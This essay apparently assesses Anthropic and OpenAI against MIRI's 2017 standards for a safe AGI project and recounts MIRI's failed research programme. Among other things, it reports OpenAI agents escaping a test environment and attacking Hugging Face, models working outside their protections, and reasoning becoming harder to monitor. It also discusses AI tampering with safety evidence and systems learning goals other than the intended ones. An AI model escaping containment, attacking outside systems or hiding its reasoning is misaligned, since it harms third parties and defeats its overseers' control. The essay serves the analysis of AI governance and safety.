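For adequate command, Yudkowsky wanted everyone with authority over the project, including every board member, to understand fully how difficult and dangerous alignment is, because whoever controls the AGI, legally or in practice, can undo every other precaution. He thought the board should not even object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public. Yudkowsky was thinking of particular people. He believed that Google's co-founder Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically and might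 object to alignment as an attempt to keep AI "chained up". Elon Musk, who sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018, had apparently wanted in 2015 to publish the code of superhuman AI.

Outsiders can't check what a company's directors understand, but governance documents show who has to approve what. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the company changed the policy in February 2026. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic set up the trust to represent the public interest in its governance. In April it also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews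 of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

These rules put more people in a position to object, but they don't give anyone a veto over every dangerous release. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have required board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level. Investors may also gain influence. Anthropic (2026) has announced that it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed a draft of the paperwork required to sell shares to the public. More shareholders would mean more people with a financial reason to prefer speed.

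Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with their models. This recognizes that a company's own leaders might be the danger, which comes close to Yudkowsky's worry about command. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally.

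Yudkowsky's standard for the common good requires a project to commit explicitly to something like CEV as its long-term goal. In the meantime, the project must put not destroying humanity first and hold back from many things that seem like good ideas to its leaders. He thought a mission statement about moral humility was not enough, because the people who run the first AGI could veto anything that anyone later wanted to do with such systems.

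Anthropic instead aims for its models to do the world more good than harm, which allows it to accept a serious risk for a large enough benefit. Williams and Freund pointed out that the company could now publish a report calling the risk unacceptably high and still justify deployment. Anthropic replies, in effect, that stopping would not remove the risk if less careful companies carried on. Yudkowsky also thought a careful developer had to stay ahead of careless ones. He and Anthropic disagree more about how much risk a developer may create to keep up with rivals than about the danger those rivals pose.

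### Keeping ideas and code inside

Adequate closure means everyone on the project understands and agrees with the need for secrecy, and information goes only to people who need it. In a project with only a token commitment to secrecy, somebody always objects that another group will publish the same idea six months later. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to be able to keep a discovery quiet without having to answer suspicions of arrogance or laziness, because leaks would destroy the lead that gives the project time for safety work.

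Some companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, fail this standard by choice because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic keeps its weights private. In plans it published in 2024, it described several levels of clearance and rules that limit which employees can see its training techniques. These plans are fairly close to Yudkowsky's silos, but they don't show that everyone in the company agrees with the secrecy.

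Competitors can also learn from a company that sells access to its model, even if the company publishes nothing. They may train their own models on its outputs, a method known as distillation, or hire away its staff. One reader of Yudkowsky's document similarly noted that researchers can quit and join or start a competing project, however good the security is. It is hard for a business with millions of customers to be as closed as Yudkowsky had in mind.

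Another reader objected to the standard itself, arguing that secrecy encourages groupthink and that every additional person who understands a project might warn its leaders before they do something stupid. Developers can partly answer this objection by keeping their training methods secret while showing outsiders the evidence about safety. Anthropic does something like this when it publishes risk reports with sensitive details removed. But reviewers who can't see how a company trained a model may miss a danger that comes from the training.

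Yudkowsky considered security adequate only if even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the project's secrets unnoticed. All staff would undergo screening similar to that for a government security clearance. The AGI's code would run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, not on a commercial cloud service such as Amazon's. He wanted this much security because he expected the project to have, for at least a year, code that a thief could turn into something deadly.

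Anthropic's own account of its security shows that it falls short. In May 2025 the company put into effect a set of protections called ASL-3. Its published plans for these included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, planting fake weights to detect intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening devices. But that same month it amended the standard so that it need not protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Yudkowsky's screening was supposed to catch such thieves, including an employee recruited by a foreign government.

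According to Williams and Freund, level 4 on RAND's scale of security for model weights would defend against theft by states, and Anthropic now only recommends it for the industry as a whole. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable attackers when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND considers this "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade seems closer to level 4, since he allowed for a government that made an unusual effort. His "excellent" grade was military security, but he doubted that anyone could obtain it without handing control to people who would fail on command and the common good.

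He wrote mainly about intruders getting in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that other AI models had already worked outside their test environments and protections. A server room without a network connection would help against both problems, since it blocks network traffic in both directions.

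OpenAI responded by isolating untrusted code more strongly, tightening network restrictions and removing shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also reduced "standing privileges", meaning access that accounts keep even when they don't need it. These measures are sensible but fairly basic by the standards of 2017, and OpenAI was still introducing them when it had a model that might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks.

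### The requirement that outsiders can't measure

Yudkowsky called the alignment mindset "the real killer" among his requirements. The people running an adequate project understand that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Their technical leader has proved able to invent new and deep safety measures, and has practically unlimited authority to enforce them. They build the minimal AGI and give it the least dangerous thinking that will do the job. They write down every assumption behind the AGI's safety as a plain factual claim rather than a hope, and keep checking whether each is true.

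He didn't believe written instructions could replace such a leader, even if a brilliant programmer followed them. Some ideas would turn out to be wrong or missing, and someone would have to notice before a disaster and come up with something better than a patch.

A project that lacks such a person may be unable to find one. Yudkowsky cited "Graham's Design Paradox", named after the programmer and investor Paul Graham, which holds that managers with no taste in design can't hire good designers because they can't tell who is good. Similarly, managers who don't understand alignment can't distinguish a deep safety researcher from someone who makes empty statements about risk. Yudkowsky had supposed that America's National Security Agency could run a good AI project, but a commenter doubted this for a similar reason. The agency does well at tasks such as breaking into a particular router, the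 commenter argued, because even managers without technical knowledge can see whether the break-in worked, but those managers couldn't tell whether someone's machine-learning research was any good.

Outsiders can see whether companies meet some parts of this standard. The leading companies sell general-purpose models and keep making them more capable, rather than building minimal systems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists at least five models that Anthropic released between February and June 2026.

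The companies do better at writing down their reasoning. In its risk reports, Anthropic sets out what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it has and why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund wrote that no other leading company explains such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic also recommends that developers allow for possible tampering with the evidence by AI once it does much of the research behind a safety assessment, which suggests at least some interest in alignment.

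Checking the assumptions is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that it had to rely on more subjective judgements than it liked. In biology, Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory trials haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but it still has to make some of its decisions without knowing whether an important assumption is true.

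### How long are the leads?

Yudkowsky's remaining requirement was enough resources to give the project a lead of at least one year, and preferably two. Epoch AI has the best public data on such leads. It combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each language model and records which model has the highest score at any time.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

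According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch counted models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, however small the margin. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with a margin of error of several points for each, so either could have been ahead. If Epoch had counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would have been moderately longer.

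Companies that publish their models' weights are not far behind those that don't. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The conversion between months and points is rough, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Open-weight models matter to the 2017 plan because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

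A lead on a public index may be shorter or longer than the real one, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. If the leader waits a time a between finishing a model and releasing it, and its rival waits a time b, then

private lead = public lead + a − b.

Suppose the public lead is 7 weeks, and the leader held its model back for 20 weeks while the rival held its model back for 4. The private lead is then 23 weeks. If instead the leader waited 4 weeks and the rival 20, the private lead is −9 weeks, which means the apparent leader was 9 weeks behind.

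Such waits do occur. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on tests of its model Astra, which the public could not yet use. OpenAI said it had also planned or begun large training runs for future versions of Astra. A ranking of released models would have missed all of this, along with any unpublished research insights, which Yudkowsky counted as part of a project's resources.

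So public data can't rule out that some company has a secret lead of a year. But a company with a public lead of seven weeks would need to hold back its models about ten months longer than its closest rival to have a lead that long. That would be expensive for a business that sells access to its best model, and nothing these companies have published suggests it. The index is also only a proxy for what MIRI cared about, how soon each developer could build an AGI. A company with a lower score today might be closer to the idea needed to build one.

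### Would a developer spend its lead on safety?

MIRI's condition also requires the developer to be willing to use up its lead, since the lead doesn't help otherwise. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, seemed to promise this. Under it, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

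Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it keeps its existing protections whatever others do, but it will adopt certain stronger ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses "will no longer apply" if the company believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

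Anthropic explained that the total danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

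The earlier promise had never been absolute. In the original policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Under the second version, a competitor only had to be about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, so the change worried them less than it worried others.

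Anthropic's new position resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It is also close to what MIRI wanted from an adequate project, which would use its lead to be careful. But the condition, a clear lead, would rarely be met. If a clear lead means close to a year, no model on Epoch's index has had one since GPT-4. Because rivals' best models may be secret, a company can seldom be sure that it is ahead.

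The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is ahead of its competitors, and even then only until it changes its mind. He also complained that the policy doesn't require the company to do anything before releasing a model. Some of the protections do apply whatever competitors do, so his reading is harsh. But he is right that the commitment is weakest when two companies are evenly matched, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

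After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later let these jobs resume one at a time, after checking each. It kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

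Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying the new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and come at "great cost". Outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at between $4 million and $15 million. Many other jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to safer systems, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment jobs. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that all this had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks". The company then gave the model only to the US government and selected security partners, and planned to widen access once it was confident that the safeguards had the right balance.

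The longer holds are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than a fixed-length pause is, because their end depended on a safety condition. OpenAI held back the larger runs while it set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment, and the other jobs had to meet a new security standard before resuming.

The table compares the measured leads and the completed pauses with the one-year minimum of 2017.

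| What | Length | Share of one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's time at the top of Epoch's index | 352 days | 96% |
| OpenAI's longest lead with o1-mini and o1 together | 194 days | 53% |
| Average lag of open-weight models in 2026 | about 4 months | 33% |
| Longest lead of a single model since GPT-4 | 98 days | 27% |
| Median lead since GPT-4 | about 7 weeks | 13% |
| OpenAI's hold on a large training run in summer 2026 | less than 2 months | under 16% |
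| OpenAI's pause in other advanced training | 2 weeks | 4% |

The pauses are short compared with a year, but two weeks is more than a quarter of the typical lead, so OpenAI gave up something of value. A company that paused for a whole year would probably fall well behind, because a new model has taken the top place about seven times a year since February 2024.

OpenAI also used most of its summer pause to improve the containment of its models, which was reasonable after an attack. But MIRI wanted a lead so that developers would have time to redesign the system itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expected this to take months once developers found that they couldn't align the system.

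### Are these the right standards?

The developers have a serious case that they are taking adequate care. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build safeguards it might otherwise have postponed, such as programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. A third party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. When OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it announced this the next day, and it delayed a valuable product.

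Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, though few industries have volunteered this much information about how their products might cause a disaster. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to leave out of its reports. Under the February policy, it had to let outsiders review a report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had removed significant parts of the text. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to do such reviews more widely. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could help create some by promising to work with them.

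The opposite complaint is that MIRI's standards are too strict to be useful. A LessWrong moderator who recommended Yudkowsky's document to readers in 2022 agreed that no AI company was equipped to deploy AGI safely. But the moderator noticed that Yudkowsky often described something desirable and then warned that pursuing it would make things worse, and wanted to know which improvements were feasible. If every company fails, the grades are also of little use to governments and employees choosing between a careful developer and a reckless one. The "improving" grades could help with this, although Yudkowsky put little weight on them.

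A strict standard can be correct even if no one can meet it. A bridge that needs steel no one can make shouldn't be built. Whether the same is true of AGI depends on how long alignment takes and how dangerous a stolen or half-finished system would be. Someone who expects alignment to add only a few weeks can accept a seven-week lead, and won't be much troubled by Yudkowsky's verdict. Yudkowsky's estimates of the delay rest on analogies with other kinds of engineering and on his own judgement, so they can't settle the question.

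His judgement matters even more for the alignment mindset. He wrote that a group newly persuaded to start an AGI project would almost certainly lack this mindset unless it trusted him or Soares. He thought Christiano was the only other person attempting alignment work of the right depth, and that Christiano's scheme would take far too many resources. He may have been right about how few people worked on the problem this way in 2017. But the design paradox applies to his readers too. If people without the mindset can't recognise it in others, most people can't check whether Yudkowsky has it or can judge who else does.

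This objection is strong against only one of the six requirements. Nobody needs to trust Yudkowsky to measure a developer's lead or to assess whether its security would stop a foreign state's spy. On the public evidence, no developer has a one-year lead. Anthropic's own security standard does not cover such spies, and OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 rebuilding systems from which its agents had escaped. Even without the alignment mindset requirement, neither company meets the conditions MIRI set in 2017.

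## What research did MIRI do for this plan, and why did it fail?

Even a careful project with a long lead would have to understand its own AGI. MIRI called this white-box understanding and hoped its research would help developers achieve it. Late in development, developers should know how the system breaks a problem into subproblems, which parts of the system work on each one, and how those parts interact. They should be able to explain what all of the AGI-level computation is for, and why the system as a whole is both safe and effective.

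They would also have to state and check every basic assumption behind that explanation, and change the system only in ways that left them able to explain it. A team that understood the current version perfectly would fail the condition if further training produced a version it couldn't explain.

Tests can't provide this kind of understanding on their own, because they show how a system behaves only in the cases somebody tried, and an AGI that carries out a pivotal act will be doing something for the first time.

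### The comparison with secure software

MIRI compared an understandable AGI to secure software, which developers design so that security professionals can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. It referred readers to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a security expert explains her work to a philanthropist.

Coral describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

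10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300,

so at a billion inputs a second, nobody would hit one by accident before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to find one. Coral thinks the danger comes from the search more than from the attacker's hostility. A powerful AI also searches for whatever achieves its goal, so it may find flaws that years of ordinary use would not reveal.

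Most programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it and hide the key. But the computer has to be able to find the key, so a thief might too. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to unscramble. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The designers no longer have to assume that nobody can read the file.

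Hiding seven keys in seven places would be a poor substitute. If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of finding each key independently, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance of a bug that lets the thief read the whole disk, the extra keys can't reduce the risk below 5 per cent.

People with what Yudkowsky calls a security mindset try to remove assumptions from their "safety-story", the explanation of why a system is safe. Someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve very fast while its operators slept. He answered that the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, so that its safety wouldn't depend on a guess about its speed.

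The dialogue makes a good case against relying on a collection of patches. But a security designer knows exactly what a password check should do, while nobody in 2017 could describe an AGI's thinking in comparable detail. MIRI's researchers were trying to make such a description possible.

### The older research

MIRI had published its first research agenda, on "agent foundations", in 2014. Theories of decision-making often treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking down at a board, but a real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It also has to reason about itself, and some of its parts may work against others.

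The best-known result was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, such as a claim about the value of some distant digit of pi. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that no AI engineer was using the result or was supposed to. He valued it because researchers previously couldn't write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities, even in principle.

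He called this "deconfusion", and illustrated it with the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By 20 he could think clearly about infinity, though he was no better a mathematician than they were, because others had developed better concepts since 1700. He thought that people were still confused in this way about "optimisation" and about "aiming" an AI at a goal.

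MIRI had scored its own progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and compared the scores with its predictions.

| Area | 2015: predicted | 2015: actual | 2016: predicted | 2016: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related problems | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
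| Specifying values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

MIRI did best on abstract questions about reasoning and worst on tolerating errors and specifying values. It classified most of its work on systems resembling advanced machine learning under those last two headings. Outsiders were divided about the older research. Daniel Dewey, who by then ran technical AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought this research had about a 10 per cent chance of being very helpful, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a three-year grant.

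### A replacement for gradient descent

The programme MIRI began in 2017 continued the search for clearer concepts but used software as well as mathematics. Its researchers built programs to test their intuitions, so MIRI could use good engineers from many backgrounds, not only an unusual kind of mathematician. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like to reason about programs mathematically.

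MIRI's main target was gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. A neural network contains a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Nobody has to decide what each number is for, so the people who train a successful network may not understand how it works.

Soares also feared that training would produce a system with the wrong goals. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, an AI trained to achieve X may learn to pursue something else that was correlated with X during training.

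MIRI therefore looked for a new basis for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and align. Its researchers tried to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent by design, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They also ran computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously tested in that way. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders know much more about its aims than its methods.

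The research aims matched the 2017 plan. Soares explained in a footnote that MIRI hoped to solve the basic problems of aligning an AGI for limited tasks, a less demanding goal than aligning a sovereign AI running CEV. He did not expect the new methods to compete with machine learning on speed or cost.

The programme fitted MIRI's forecast less well, because MIRI had just concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning and then put its main effort into an alternative. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the research's value would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But he did not think researchers could understand an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems well enough to align it, even if they made those systems much more robust. If he was right, the alternative was worth trying even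 if developers were unlikely to adopt it.

Donors gave MIRI enough money to pursue this research. By the end of 2019, its research team was about to reach 20 people, including the well-known Haskell programmer Edward Kmett.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Raised in its year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | about $3.75 million | $947,000 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | $601,000 |
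| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million (December forecast) | no formal fundraiser |

This comes to about $19 million over four years. The total covers everything MIRI did, so the new programme cost less. Part of the increase in 2020 paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

### Was the secrecy worth it?

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to no longer publish all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful, if only because others would learn from its consequences.

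Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance which alignment ideas would also make AI more powerful. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each calculation. It makes the results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it would be safe. Others might be like probability theory, which was central to developing programs that recognise cats in photographs, even though the theory can't do this by itself.

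He also reported that researchers were holding back from ideas they might have to worry about publishing. They said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. He thought most of the work was too undeveloped to help anyone else, like the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. The funding problem may have appeared quickly. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser missed its $1 million target by about $400,000, and *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they could no longer judge the research. But there were other possible reasons, such as the low price of cryptocurrency and the absence of any gift over $100,000, and MIRI didn't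 know how much each had mattered.

A reviewer who compared AI safety charities in 2019 pointed out that an organisation might publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Talented people working in isolation have often spent years on pointless work. One defender replied that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. A researcher funded by MIRI argued that donors could still judge it by what it did publish.

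MIRI published some influential work in these years. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, analysed how a trained system might itself become an optimiser with its own goals, the danger Soares had illustrated with evolution. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative, so such work doesn't help anyone assess the private programme.

The secrecy policy made more sense before the results were in than in hindsight. If the research had produced a powerful new method of optimisation, MIRI could not have taken it back after publishing it. Since the research achieved little, there was probably less to hide, and the secrecy now keeps others from learning from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some areas nobody outside really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out.

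### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares was disappointed not to have exciting results yet, but still thought they would come before too long. MIRI (2019) quoted him as saying that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, the researchers had realised that a single branch of mathematics, order theory, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

A year later Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on the programme as their main work. In MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither of them had enough hope left to keep concentrating on it. Progress had been too slow given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. With a deadline, he thought it was better to abandon slow work for something that might still give the first AGIs an alignable design.

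He didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the idea badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. A better team might succeed with the same idea if the execution was at fault, and a few more decades of research might be enough if the subject was very hard, but neither would help if the theory was wrong. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. A few of them tried to rescue the work, while others moved to different projects or left MIRI.

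His earlier optimism shows how hard such research is to judge, even for the people doing it. Researchers can feel less confused because they have made real progress, or because they have found a neat framework that leads nowhere. MIRI had expected this difficulty in 2018, when Soares conceded that only abstract arguments and weak demonstrations supported the value of its results. Outside reviewers might have recognised a dead end sooner, but no one can show that they would have.

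Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, was more positive about the decision in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). He described a large research push as a speculative idea that "had a shot at being amazing", and said it was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the last part of the programme or a follow-up to it. Outsiders can't judge whether it was a good bet without knowing what the idea was.

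After its own research failed, MIRI was no more hopeful about anyone else's. In 2020 its leaders were still pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was progressing "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and by then it was concentrating on policymakers and the public.

### Developers chose a different path

Step 8 of the plan required leading developers to steer early toward designs that were comparatively easy to understand. Instead, they built larger and larger deep-learning systems because those worked, and AI systems turned out to be, in Sabien's words, "grown rather than crafted".

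Some critics think this should have changed MIRI's conclusions more than it did. Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Asterisk magazine, argued that today's systems have little in common with those Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet the argument has stayed the same. She noted that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, so they might be less alien than MIRI feared.

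Sabien replied that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. As Sabien understood it, a system powerful enough to end wars or invent longevity technology would be very hard to make safe, even if people had built it from parts they thoroughly understood. The type of system mattered only if some design might make reliable alignment possible.

Step 8 was based on that exception. The 2017 plan required a design that developers could explain, so deep learning matters a great deal to the plan, even if it makes no difference to the argument that AGI is dangerous.

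Better results from MIRI probably would not have changed the industry's direction by themselves. A transparent alternative that was slower or more expensive than deep learning would have appealed only to a developer far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. A developer with a two-year lead might have adopted it, but one with a seven-week lead would have had a strong reason not to. Step 8 therefore depended on a long lead, which developers in the industry lack.

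### Can researchers recover the missing understanding?

If developers won't choose understandable designs, they might still learn to understand the ones they have. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing. They can record every number inside it and change any of them to see what happens, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described the limits of their method in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Even on short, simple prompts, it captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and some of what they saw might have come from their tools rather than the model. A person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Methods may have improved since, but this one was far from accounting for all of a system's AGI-level computation.

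Explaining most of a network may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose researchers could account for 99 per cent of what a system computes. If dangerous thinking were equally likely to occur anywhere, they would probably see it. But if developers keep retraining the system to remove each instance they find, as Soares warned they might, whatever survives is likely to be in the 1 per cent they can't read.

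Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is much easier than tracing a network's internal activity, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Under the 2017 condition, developers would make only changes that preserved their ability to explain the system, so they would have had reason to reject a change with this effect.

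The developers' safety decisions suggest that they are still far from meeting the condition. If Anthropic had fully understood what its model was computing, it would have relied less on subjective judgements about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

Partial understanding of a model can still prevent disasters. If a tool detected half of a model's attempts at deception, and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing all of ten attempts would be about one in a thousand. But a single way of thinking that the tool couldn't read might hide all ten.

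## Why did MIRI turn to advocating a halt?

Soares reported in December 2020 that MIRI's research had largely failed, but he had no new plan to announce. MIRI spent the next two years looking for one. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's staff continued some smaller research projects, debated with other researchers and wrote down more of their views. They did not turn to governments until 2023.

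### 2021: doubts about a public campaign

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous guests in an online chat, which MIRI published that November. One guest asked what he would have alignment researchers do if he could decide for them. He said he didn't know, and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". He hoped some part of his understanding would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. He called this a miracle, and wanted people to be ready to use it if it came.

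He thought the main obstacle was technical. Even if a handful of careful projects cooperated, they could not align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group, which would be ready between three months and two years later. He expected DeepMind to get there first. If no government stole the code at once, another developer would follow in about a year. He could imagine Anthropic holding back if it were that developer. But after two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists and rival intelligence agencies, and he didn't see how the world could survive that.

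In November 2017 he had called a two-year lead adequate. By 2021 he thought a developer with two years and no leaks would still need a miracle, so he now expected alignment to delay a developer by more than two years.

He also couldn't find the right kind of project. He had a few ideas he might have tested with machine learning, but testing them required a sizeable closed team of trustworthy people, and he didn't think anyone could run one at the time. He would have counted it as possible progress if Anthropic had let him work with five particular people, isolated from the rest of the company.

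Another guest suggested making the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky thought this might delay AGI by three months or two years, but he saw no use in a delay if everyone still died at the end. He worried that a frightened public would make it impossible for a careful project to operate, or that officials would use the fear to argue that their own country had to build AGI first. The guest replied that public opposition had surely slowed human genetic modification by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that this opposition had blocked the good uses along with the bad and driven the science into other countries, so he didn't see it as evidence that anyone could use public fear to get the result they wanted.

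Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he told the group that "Earth was never going to go down that route". Before MIRI published the chat, Critch reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky wrote in an added preface that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

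### 2022: saying it openly

That winter, MIRI published a series of debates between its staff and other researchers. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) was the last, published in March with comments from Soares, Bensinger and others. MIRI wanted to show outsiders why it was so pessimistic and to find out where they disagreed.

On 1 April Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, summarized the argument in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. By his account, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy. People should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival, and the best way to do so is to think of their work as helping humanity die with more dignity.

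If p is the probability of survival, the log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

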